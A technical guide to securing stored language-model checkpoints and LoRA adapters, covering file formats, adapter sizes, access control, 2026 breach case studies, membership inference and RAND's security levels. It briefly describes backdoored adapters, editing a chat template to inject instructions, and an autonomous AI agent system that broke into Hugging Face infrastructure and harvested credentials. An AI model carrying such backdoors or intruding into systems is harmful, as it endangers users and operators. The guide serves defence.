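# Protecting stored model checkpoints and adapters from theft and tampering

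## What checkpoints and adapters contain, and what an attacker gains by reading or changing them

A trained AI model is a set of files made up almost entirely of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who can read the files can copy the model and run it elsewhere, and anyone who can write to them can change what the model does for everyone who loads it afterwards. Protecting a stored model means controlling both kinds of access. This applies to full models, which take up gigabytes or terabytes, and to adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change how a full model behaves.

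Training a model costs far more than running it, and someone who steals the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that examined how AI companies could protect their weights from theft, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computing power to run the copy, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the arrangement of the model's layers, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The owner's monitoring and usage limits don't apply to the stolen copy because they run on the owner's servers.

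### The files in a model directory

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, then multiplies them by tables of weights (matrices) in layer after layer to predict the next token. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, sometimes with the extra state needed to resume training. The name comes from training, where machines fail so often that engineers save the model's state at intervals. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites 419 unexpected failures during 54 days of Meta's training of Llama 3.

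From here on, the example is Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion weights that Meta offers for download. The sizes below come from *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Files*, the PaddleNLP software library's listing of the directory for the version Meta tuned for conversation.

| File | Size | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Four numbered `.safetensors` files | 15.0 GB together | Hold the weights, in four pieces |
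| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 23.4 KB | Records which piece holds which matrix |
| `config.json` | 813 bytes | Gives the number and dimensions of the layers, from which software builds the empty model |
| `generation_config.json` | 148 bytes | Sets defaults for producing text, such as the amount of randomness |
| `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer.model` | 8.7 MB, 2.1 MB | Cut text into tokens and assign each a number |
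| `tokenizer_config.json` | 49.7 KB | Holds the tokenizer's settings and the chat template |
| `special_tokens_map.json` | 68 bytes | Lists tokens with a special role, such as the one that ends a text |

The remaining files in the directory are a licence, a usage policy, a README and a 48-byte file named `configuration.json`. The weights account for more than 99.9 per cent of the bytes, but the small files matter too. Hugging Face, which runs a large public hub for sharing models, explains in its guide *Tokenization in Transformers v5* that the input to a conversational model should contain special tokens marking which words come from the user and which from the assistant. The chat template adds these tokens to every conversation, so an attacker who edits the template can insert an extra instruction into each conversation without changing the weight files.

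A `.safetensors` file has a header, which records the name, shape and position of each array, followed by the arrays of numbers. It contains no code to run. Many older checkpoints use pickle, Python's general storage format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and those instructions can run an attacker's code as soon as a program loads the file. Weights can be stored without this risk. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the documentation of a library for adapters, describes the two formats as interchangeable and safetensors as the default.

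A checkpoint for resuming training holds the model's weights and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch of examples. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps three numbers for every weight: a running average of its recent gradients (which determine how training changes the weight), a running average of their squares, and a full-precision copy of the weight. According to *FastPersist* (2024), the checkpoint also records the position in the training data and the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

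*LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common layout in which one consolidated file holds the weights, while each graphics processor writes its own slice of the optimizer state. The slices include the full-precision copy, so together they contain every weight at higher precision than the weight file does. An administrator who locks the weight file but leaves the optimizer files readable has protected very little, since a thief only has to sort a flattened list of numbers back into matrices.

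### Adapters and the LoRA formula

Few organisations train a large model from nothing. Most take an existing one, the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the work they want done. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced what is now the commonest alternative, low-rank adaptation. They froze the base model and trained only a compact correction to some of its matrices:

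W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

- W is one matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns.
- W′ is the matrix that the adapted model uses in its place.
- B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W.
- r, the rank, is a small whole number that the person training the adapter chooses. It limits how complicated the correction can be.
- α is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts.

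Training starts with B set to all zeros, so W′ equals W at first, and then adjusts only A and B. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while A and B at rank 16 have 131,072 in total, 128 times fewer.

Software can keep the adapter separate, running each input through both W and BA and adding the results, so one copy of the base can serve many adapters. It can also merge the two by computing W′ once and storing it in place of W. *Vanilla LoRA*, in the FinLoRA library's documentation, gives the formula. A merged model is an ordinary full-sized checkpoint that needs no other file. Its hash, a kind of fingerprint, no longer matches that of the public base, so its user loses an easy way to check where most of the weights came from. Merging doesn't hide the adapter, because anyone with the public base can subtract its weights from those of the merged model and recover the correction, apart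 from rounding.

An adapter stored separately has its own small directory. In Hugging Face's library, `adapter_model.safetensors` holds A and B for every adapted matrix, and `adapter_config.json` holds the settings. One configuration that a user uploaded to Hugging Face has a rank of 16 and an α of 32, which doubles the correction. It lists seven kinds of matrix to adapt and names Meta-Llama-3.1-8B as the base. The field for the base's revision is empty, so the file doesn't identify the exact version the user trained on. The settings are as much a part of the model as the weights, and someone who changed α to 0 would switch the adapter off without altering the weight file.

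Checkpoints saved during an adapter's training are also small. The training program in Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* saves the adapter's weights and configuration at each checkpoint, but not the base model.

### How large the files are

A file's size affects how long it takes to steal and how likely anyone is to notice the theft. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each layer works on lists of 4,096 numbers and widens them to 14,336 in its feed-forward part. The layer's attention part, which relates tokens to one another, has eight key/value heads. A configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists 128 numbers per head, so the key and value matrices each output 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, a rank-r adapter's matrices A and B together contain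 r × (d + k) numbers.

| Matrix | Input and output | Weights in the base | Adapter weights at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 and 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Key | 4,096 and 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
| Value | 4,096 and 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
| Attention output | 4,096 and 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Gate | 4,096 and 14,336 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
| Up | 4,096 and 14,336 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
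| Down | 14,336 and 4,096 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
| One layer | | 218,103,808 | 1,310,720 |
| 32 layers | | 6,979,321,856 | 41,943,040 |

At two bytes each, the 41,943,040 adapter weights take up 83,886,080 bytes, or about 84 MB. Published counts agree. The appendix to *Turbo Connection* (2026) gives 81,920 × r weights per layer for the same model, and *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) gives a total of 41.9 million at rank 16. An adapter's size grows in proportion to the rank and with the number of matrices adapted. At rank 140, which *Turbo Connection* also covers, the file would be about 734 MB. By adapting only the query and value matrices, at rank 4, Hu and colleagues cut the checkpoint for GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 175 billion weights, from 350 GB to 35 MB.

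The base has some weights outside the table. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. A matrix of 128,256 by 4,096 turns tokens into numbers at the start, and another of the same size turns numbers into token scores at the end. Together they have 1,050,673,152 weights, and some short normalisation lists have another 266,240. Adding these to the weights in the table gives 8,030,261,248, or 16.06 GB at two bytes each. PaddleNLP's 15.0 GB is the same quantity in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 per cent larger than decimal ones.

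Han and colleagues count 14 bytes per weight in a training checkpoint, 2 for the working copy and 12 for the three numbers Adam uses. For Llama 3 8B, which has 8.03 billion weights, that comes to 112.4 GB, and the checkpoint Sun and colleagues used in their loading tests was 112.47 GB. One of their training runs wrote 1,799.52 GB in total, equal to sixteen such checkpoints.

Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a thief would need about 7 seconds to copy the 84 MB adapter, 21 minutes for the base model and two and a half hours for the training checkpoint. RAND considers the size of frontier models, the most capable of their time, an advantage for defenders because copying terabytes is easier to monitor or prevent, but that advantage doesn't extend to a file as small as the adapter.

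### Read access and write access

An attacker with read access can steal a checkpoint or adapter by copying it. The original stays intact, so the owner may not notice for months. Write access allows tampering, in which the attacker edits or replaces a file and waits for somebody to load it.

Research on attacks does not always distinguish reading weights from modifying them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers by what they can reach and puts both abilities in one category. In object storage, the kind of cloud service that keeps files in containers called buckets, downloading and uploading are separate permissions, and an account may have either without the other. For example, outsiders can download a public model such as Llama 3.1 8B but cannot alter the copy on Meta's page. Write-only access is less familiar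 but also ordinary. A company may let a training job upload checkpoints to a bucket but not download any. An intruder who takes over that job cannot steal the stored models, but can replace them unless the bucket forbids overwriting.

Some attackers need no access to the victim's storage. They publish a malicious adapter and wait for the victim to download it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studies this kind of attacker, who cannot change the base model but can still give the combined model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

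Secrecy and integrity therefore need separate decisions. RAND limited its study to theft, copying and mimicry, and saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once the model is public. That is clearly right for theft, but a hospital that runs a downloaded copy of Llama still has to stop people from altering it, even though anyone may read it.

The value of a stolen adapter depends on its base model. A and B are corrections to particular matrices in the base and produce nothing by themselves. Loading fails if the adapter is used with a base that has different dimensions. If the dimensions match but the weights differ, the adapter may load without an error, but its corrections are applied to weights they weren't trained for. The result may still be partly usable if the two bases are similar, such as two versions of one model. So a thief who takes an adapter for a secret base has to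 steal the base as well. If the base is public, the thief needs to steal only the 84 MB adapter, which holds everything the owner's fine-tuning added. The configuration file usually names the base, and Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page has ready-made commands for running that model.

### Identities, access tokens, hashes and signatures

An identity is a person, program, or service account (an account for software) to which a storage system grants permissions. Under the rule of least privilege, each identity gets only the permissions its work requires.

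An access token, which is unrelated to the tokens of text above, is a secret string that a program sends with its requests in place of a password. Anyone who holds the string has the permissions of the identity it belongs to, so an attacker with a leaked token can steal a model if the token grants read permission and tamper with it if the token grants write permission.

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it is the same length for an 84 MB adapter as for a 112 GB checkpoint. If any byte of the file changes, so does the hash. A manifest lists every file in a model with its hash. It should include the small files, because editing a chat template or α can change how the model behaves.

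Comparing a file's hash with a recorded value reveals a change only if the attacker could not also alter the recorded value. Someone who can replace both a weight file and the manifest that lists its hash can make the two match. A signature solves this problem. The publisher creates it from the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who approved that hash. The signature does not show that the file is safe, since a publisher can also sign a backdoored adapter.

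## Where copies of a model lie, and how they have been exposed or stolen

Protecting a model starts with an inventory of every place that holds its files and the identities that can read or write there, because nobody can set permissions on a copy they've forgotten about. Training, testing and running a model all produce copies, each with its own permissions, and a thief needs access to only the least protected one.

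### Making the inventory

Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on letters from its claims department, producing a rank-16 adapter of 84 MB. The training program first writes to a disk on the training machine or to a file system that several machines share. If it saves ten checkpoints during the run, the disk holds ten versions of the adapter, usually next to the claims letters. A script then uploads the final version to a bucket. The file's location is recorded in the model registry, a catalogue that lists model versions and shows which is in use. The company may also put the adapter on a private hub page for colleagues to download.

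More copies appear once people start using the model. Each server that runs it keeps the base model and the adapter in a local cache to avoid downloading them again after a restart. Backup software copies the training disk and perhaps the bucket. An engineer investigating a bad answer downloads the adapter to a laptop. If the company hires an outside provider to train or run the model, the provider's disks, caches and backups hold copies too.

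| Copy | Who can usually read it | Who can usually write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training disk | The training job, everyone with an account on the machine, and other teams' jobs if they share the file system | Mostly the same people and programs |
| Bucket | Every identity the access policy allows, or the whole internet if the bucket is public | Training jobs, release scripts and administrators |
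| Registry entry | Anyone who looks up models | Whoever approves releases |
| Private hub page | Members of the organisation and anyone holding one of their access tokens | Members with write permission and anyone holding one of their write tokens |
| Serving cache | The serving program and the server's administrators | The same, plus any script that fills the cache |
| Backup | Backup administrators and anyone who can restore files | The backup software and its administrators |
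| Laptop | Its user and every program the user runs | The same |
| Outside provider | The provider's staff and systems, and possibly those of its cloud host | The same |

The table shows the usual pattern, but an actual inventory has to come from the policies in force. Registry entries and serving caches need particular care against tampering. Someone who edits a registry entry can direct servers to a different file without touching the approved one. Editing a serving cache changes what that server loads at its next restart, while the copy in the bucket still matches its recorded hash.

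Output paths in the training jobs' settings show where the first copies were saved, and the bucket's download logs, if enabled, show who made others. Searching disks and laptops for `adapter_config.json` finds adapters that are too small to show up in a list of large files. Searching by hash finds only exact duplicates, so it misses merged models and quantised ones, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Both are still useful to a thief. A deleted file may also be recoverable, since many buckets keep earlier versions, hubs keep a page's history, and backups may still contain the file.

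### The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Breach reports often use "exposed" for files that an intruder could have opened, did open or copied. A model that was only reachable may still be secret, but once it has been copied, its owner can't make it secret again. The public evidence about the breaches at Fireworks AI, a company in San Mateo, California, that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, falls somewhere between showing access and showing theft.

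Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October 2026. An intruder had used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables from evaluation jobs (tests of how well a model performs) in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. The company reported only this breach in a bulletin on 9 October. It had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or personal information, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

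Fireworks warned its customer Uber, the ride-hailing company, on 9 October, and Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks. By 13 October, Uber had determined that the attackers had also reached personal information, according to da Costa's *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor*.

In the second breach, on 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day the intruder used the provider to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised workload "that led to additional customer data impact", according to the company's account quoted in Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day. It has reported no further successful access to its customer platform since 25 October. An unnamed person cited in Claims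 Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, said the intruder had reached tens of thousands of files, some of them with customer data.

On 9 November, Fireworks updated its bulletin to say that the investigation had found an impact on "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. A month earlier, in its first statement, the company had reported no evidence that anyone had touched a customer's model. That statement may have been accurate at the time, but a customer who read it as an all-clear would have been wrong.

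Little has been published about the weights. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the early-October breach, and the wording quoted by TechRadar suggests the same. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the updated bulletin, gives a single list for both breaches: descriptions of customers' resources, billing records and, for a few customers, secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights. "Unfinished" suggests checkpoints from training jobs still under way. Such files can be worth stealing, because a checkpoint from late in a training run behaves much like the final model. It's unclear whether they were full checkpoints or adapters, and how many customers owned them. It's also unclear whether the intruder copied them out or only had access to them, since "impact" could mean either.

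Fireworks attributes the first breach to a known criminal group that was after money, and hasn't named anyone for the second. It describes the attacks as LLMjacking, in which criminals steal the credentials for someone's AI service and resell the access while the victim pays the bills. If that's right, the thieves may have wanted the credentials only to resell access, and not to take the weights that those credentials could reach.

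Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, and notified the police. According to 杨, it revoked and replaced credentials and service accounts, removed excess privileges, closed network paths between systems and restricted who could read its storage. It also suspended customers' dataset uploads and downloads for some services and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. The investigation was still open in mid-November, and Fireworks did not rule out finding more.

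Credentials limited to a single customer's job and valid for an hour or so would have given the first intruder much less to read. Keeping customers' files off development machines would have been the useful control against the second. Fireworks said it had no evidence of any leak of the prompts and answers that pass through its running models, and by default it doesn't store them. Customers can likewise reduce what is stored by deleting checkpoints from a provider as soon as the training job ends. Notion, a maker of workplace software, deleted everything it had at Fireworks only on 3 November, ten days after the second break-in.

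#### How one key led to a tampered download

One stored secret can lead an intruder to customers' data. In the Fireworks AI hack, the intruder obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion customers' workspaces, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). On 2 November, Notion had reason to believe that the intruder had reached only synthetic test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Fireworks warned on 6 November that real customer records were affected, and the list of affected data was final on 8 November. Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers, according to the Russian business outlet Инк.

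Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, suffered the most instructive damage. It had given Fireworks an access key to a bucket that the two companies used for sharing data. The key could only read. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes what followed:

1. The attacker used the key to copy the bucket, which held records of sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025.
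2. Some of those records contained passwords and keys. They belonged to under 0.01 per cent of Cursor's customers, but they were enough to open some of the company's online tools.
3. Inside those tools the attacker found further credentials, and one of them could write to the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace, where users download add-ons for the editor.
4. On 29 October the attacker put an altered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, into the cache. It tried to install a backdoor for remote access on the user's machine.

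The altered copy stayed up for about eleven hours and went to at most 5,000 users. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor's statement that the attacker placed the files "directly on the cache". The attacker therefore bypassed any checks Cursor ran on new uploads. The attack changed ordinary software and no models, but a model server that loads whatever is in its cache has the same weakness. Checking each file as it loads would catch the tampering.

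A read-only key can expose files to tampering as well as theft, although people commonly assume it puts only secrecy at risk. This can happen when the files it opens contain credentials, as training data made from chat logs or code often does. Someone who can read a bucket that holds an adapter and its training examples may therefore find credentials that grant write access.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

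A break-in at a large hub could affect everyone who downloads from it. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system got into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder collected cloud credentials, moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, and it checked its published software packages and found them clean.

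Private models can be stolen as well as tampered with. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached any customer data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. A finding of "no evidence of tampering" also depends on what a company can compare its files against. A user who had recorded a model's hashes before July could check that model without relying on the hub's investigation.

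### Other routes to stored models

#### Leaked tokens

In December 2023 the security company Lasso found more than 1,600 Hugging Face access tokens exposed publicly on the hub and on the code-hosting site GitHub. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* gives this count and names Microsoft and Google among the organisations at risk. Programmers usually leak tokens by publishing scripts that contain them. Depending on its permissions, a leaked token might let whoever finds it download private models or replace public ones. The finding shows that models were reachable but doesn't establish whether anyone took or changed them.

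In mid-2024, an outsider may have obtained secrets belonging to Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting demonstrations of models. Those secrets included hub tokens, which the company revoked. SC Media also reports that Hugging Face then abolished organisation-wide tokens, because nobody could trace their use to a person, and planned to replace older tokens that granted general read or write access with fine-grained ones. If a programmer accidentally published a fine-grained token limited to reading a single adapter, whoever found it could read only that adapter. Automatically scanning code before publication would prevent many such leaks.

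#### Keys that allow queries

Some leaked keys give access to models but not to their files. In 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left an API key in a public GitHub repository. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, some apparently trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

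Whoever held the key could query those models and read the answers, but nobody has reported a theft of weights. Query access is a lesser loss because the owner can end it by cancelling the key. It can still do harm if a model repeats confidential information from its training data. The failure was mainly in the follow-up. The scan found the key within the first weeks, but the warning went to one person and nothing cancelled the key automatically. A thirty-day expiry date would have ended the access even if nobody read the warning email.

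#### Weak walls between a provider's customers

A provider normally runs many customers' jobs on the same machines and separates them with containers, which give each job its own view of the files and network. Containers share the machine's operating system, so a flaw or a wrong setting can let a job escape its container. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, spent about a year testing this separation at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They uploaded malicious models, broke out of their containers and reached other customers' data. "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code," Wiz researcher Hillai Ben-Sasson told TechTarget (*Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, 2024).

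The researchers reported the flaws to all three companies, which fixed them. They showed that people who started with only the ability to upload a model could reach customers' private models at all three providers, but not whether anyone else had found the same way in before them. Customers can't repair a provider's isolation, but they can ask whether their jobs share machines with other customers' jobs, and pay for separate machines if the model justifies the cost.

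#### Standing access for a supplier

Many companies give a supplier's software access to their cloud storage by creating a role, a set of permissions that the supplier's account can assume whenever it needs to. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) report in *Trusted by Default* that between 14 and 26 October 2026 an attacker used credentials from an account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company, to assume such roles in several customers' environments. The attacker gathered configuration details and secrets, and accessed files in S3, Amazon's object storage. The investigation wasn't specifically about models, but checkpoints stored there would have been as exposed as any other files the role covered.

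The storage system accepted the attacker's requests as coming from a trusted partner, so the strength of the owner's own passwords made no difference. The owner can reduce this risk by limiting the supplier's role to the buckets its work requires and removing the role when the contract ends. In the insurance company's inventory, a supplier therefore belongs on the list of readers even if it has never opened the model's bucket.

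### How common exposure is

Individual cases can't show how many models strangers can access, and the available counts measure only related things. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, beginning with Fireworks. The count had reached 14 by early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). It covers only public announcements, so it leaves out platforms that didn't notice or disclose an incident. It also can't yield a rate, because it doesn't include the total number of platforms. Wiz, which employs both researchers, found neither a common flaw nor enough evidence to blame one group for all the incidents.

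The intruders in these incidents were looking mainly for stored access keys, especially keys to AI models. Read and McCarthy tracked two business keys that had leaked through one of the platforms. Somebody tested each with a single request within 30 minutes of the reported theft. For the next few days the keys received only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently from a program checking that they still worked. Heavy use of the first key began four days after the test and reached about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The second appeared after seven days in what looked like a resale pool and received about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, according to Infobae. At list prices, the two cases together cost more than $100,000.

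Those keys gave access to models' answers, and a thief with a key to a bucket would behave differently, but the timing is still a useful guide. At 100 megabits a second, 30 minutes is enough to copy the adapter or the whole base model. Cancelling a key the same afternoon might still protect a large training checkpoint, but it would be too late for the adapter. Because the first days were quiet, an alarm for unusual volume would not have gone off until the fourth day, and a single adapter download adds little to any bucket's traffic. An alarm for downloads from unfamiliar addresses is more likely to catch the theft.

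Model servers, the programs that load weights and answer requests, also hold copies of a model. Some accept requests from anyone unless the owner changes the settings. Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected model server. It logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Most of the senders were looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or probing for configuration files. One sent the full working instructions of an attack program that was trying to use someone else's model to plan its break-ins.

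Evidence from a single decoy server suggests that strangers are likely to find any real server left open, but it doesn't show how many such servers exist. An open server mostly lets strangers use the model at the owner's expense, rather than take its files. However, some server programs accept administrative commands through the same connection, and these may include commands to copy or delete models. The owner of an open server should therefore check which commands it would have accepted before concluding that the weights are safe.

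### What a stolen adapter reveals about its training data

A thief who copies the insurance company's adapter gets a model that writes good claims letters, and may also be able to learn about the people in the letters it was trained on. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the training examples more probable, and it tends to raise their probability more than that of similar text. In an attack called membership inference, the attacker uses this difference to try to tell whether a particular record was in the training set.

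The usual measure is the loss, the average surprise of a model at each token of a text:

L(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

- x is a text of n tokens, and xᵢ is the token at position i.
- p is the probability that the model gives to that token after seeing the ones before it.
- The sum runs over all n tokens. A low L means that the model found the text easy to predict.

A low loss alone proves little, because some texts are easy for any model. The attacker needs a comparison, and whoever steals an adapter for a public base has an ideal one, namely the same model with the adapter switched off:

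s(x) = L_base(x) − L_adapted(x)

Suppose the base gives each token of a certain letter a typical probability of 0.10, and the adapted model gives 0.40. The losses are 2.30 and 0.92, and s is 1.39. For a letter in the same style that was not in the training set, the adapter might raise the probability only from 0.10 to 0.20, which makes s about 0.69. The thief guesses that any letter above some threshold between the two was a training example. (These numbers are invented to show the calculation.)

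To test whether a letter was in the training data, the thief must already have the letter or a good guess at its wording. The threshold is also hard to set without a set of the company's letters known not to be in the training data, because the adapter makes all claims letters more probable to some degree. When few of the candidate letters were in the training data, wrong flags make up a larger share of the results. Suppose a test recognises 40 per cent of training letters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 candidate letters, of which 50 were in the training set, it would flag 20 correctly and 19 wrongly. A flag that is right about half the time is poor evidence about any one person, but it may be enough for a blackmailer or a journalist who can check the answer elsewhere.

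In an extraction attack, the thief uses the stolen model to try to recover training text that they don't have. The thief supplies the beginning of a letter that was probably in the training set, such as a standard opening and a name, and lets the model continue. If the set contained the letter many times, or the training program went through the set many times, the model may reproduce it. Some of these attempts can also be made through an ordinary query service, but there the provider can limit the number of requests and look for suspicious ones, which it can't do when the thief runs a stolen copy.

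Even a small adapter can have room, in principle, for everything it was trained on. Ten thousand letters of 3,000 characters each come to about 30 MB of plain text, and the adapter is 84 MB. How much it actually retains depends on its rank, how often each record is repeated and how unusual the record is. An owner can estimate this by running the same membership test on letters held back from training. A full training checkpoint may reveal more than the weights alone, because the optimizer's running averages come directly from the most recent batches of examples.

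Removing names and account numbers before training is the simplest protection, and it works whether the thief gets the adapter or the data. Differential privacy gives a formal limit. It requires that for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the owner chooses. The training program achieves this by capping the influence of each example on every adjustment and adding random noise. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who starts with even odds about whether a record was in the set can never become more than 73 per cent sure, whatever test they run on the stolen file. The noise usually makes the model somewhat worse at its job, and the limit covers one record at a time, so a customer who appears in forty letters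 gets much weaker protection than one who appears in a single letter.

A thief who finds the letters stored beside the adapter needs none of this effort. At Fireworks, a single sentence of the updated bulletin covered both datasets and incomplete models. An inventory of the model's files should therefore list the training data wherever it is stored with them. In most cases, the company can delete that data from the training disk and the provider's storage on the day the job finishes.

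## How much protection is expected: security levels, official guidance and law

Once an inventory shows which copies exist, the owner must decide how strongly to protect each one. That depends on who might attack the file, what it is worth, and how much harm would follow if somebody stole or changed it. An owner who buys controls before settling these points can easily buy the wrong ones. Disk encryption, for example, does not protect against an employee whose account can open the decrypted file.

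A useful security target specifies an attacker and an outcome, such as "a criminal with one employee's password cannot copy the adapter". Unlike "the model is secure", that claim is specific enough for a tester to try to disprove.

Theft and tampering need separate security goals because the motives differ. A rival with an equally good model gains little by stealing another one. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that when rival countries' AI projects are equally advanced, each has a stronger incentive to sabotage the other's models.

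### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 report on model theft ranks attacks in five classes of operational capacity (OC), according to the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
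| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies |
| OC3 (insiders) | Fewer resources and less expertise, but access to sensitive systems | Much less | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations |

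Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL2 would probably stop most OC2 attacks, and one at SL3 would probably stop criminal groups and insiders.

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, abusing existing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it through a wrong setting or a forgotten copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people.

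RAND scored the likelihood that a single operation from each class would succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 defences, and counted real progress towards the weights as success, even if the theft was not completed.

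| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Even an amateur has a 20 to 40 per cent chance of making progress by attacking a badly protected copy, so an inventory of copies matters at every security level.

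The scores are rough averages of expert judgement, not measured frequencies. RAND interviewed 32 people, who largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but agreed much less about states. According to the report's text, eight attack vectors are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, while its summary figure shows about a dozen that are feasible only for states.

Repeated attempts are a bigger problem when turning these scores into a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

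P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

RAND gives a score of 1 to an attack vector with a 10 per cent chance of success. It generally added a defence to a security level only if the attackers that level is meant to stop scored above 1 on the vector the defence blocks. RAND acknowledged that many attempts raise the overall risk. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance, would succeed at least once with a probability of 65 per cent. Real attempts are rarely independent, since the same defence may stop all of them, but an owner who expects constant attacks shouldn't treat a score of 1 as no risk.

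### What each security level requires

The table gives RAND's measures for four matters that affect stored weights directly. Each level also includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Weight storage | Copies | Access | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly standard cloud storage, with at least 128-bit encryption where possible | No specific limit | Relevant groups of employees only; a log of who opened the weights and when | Basic security training; trust in staff to keep files on company systems |
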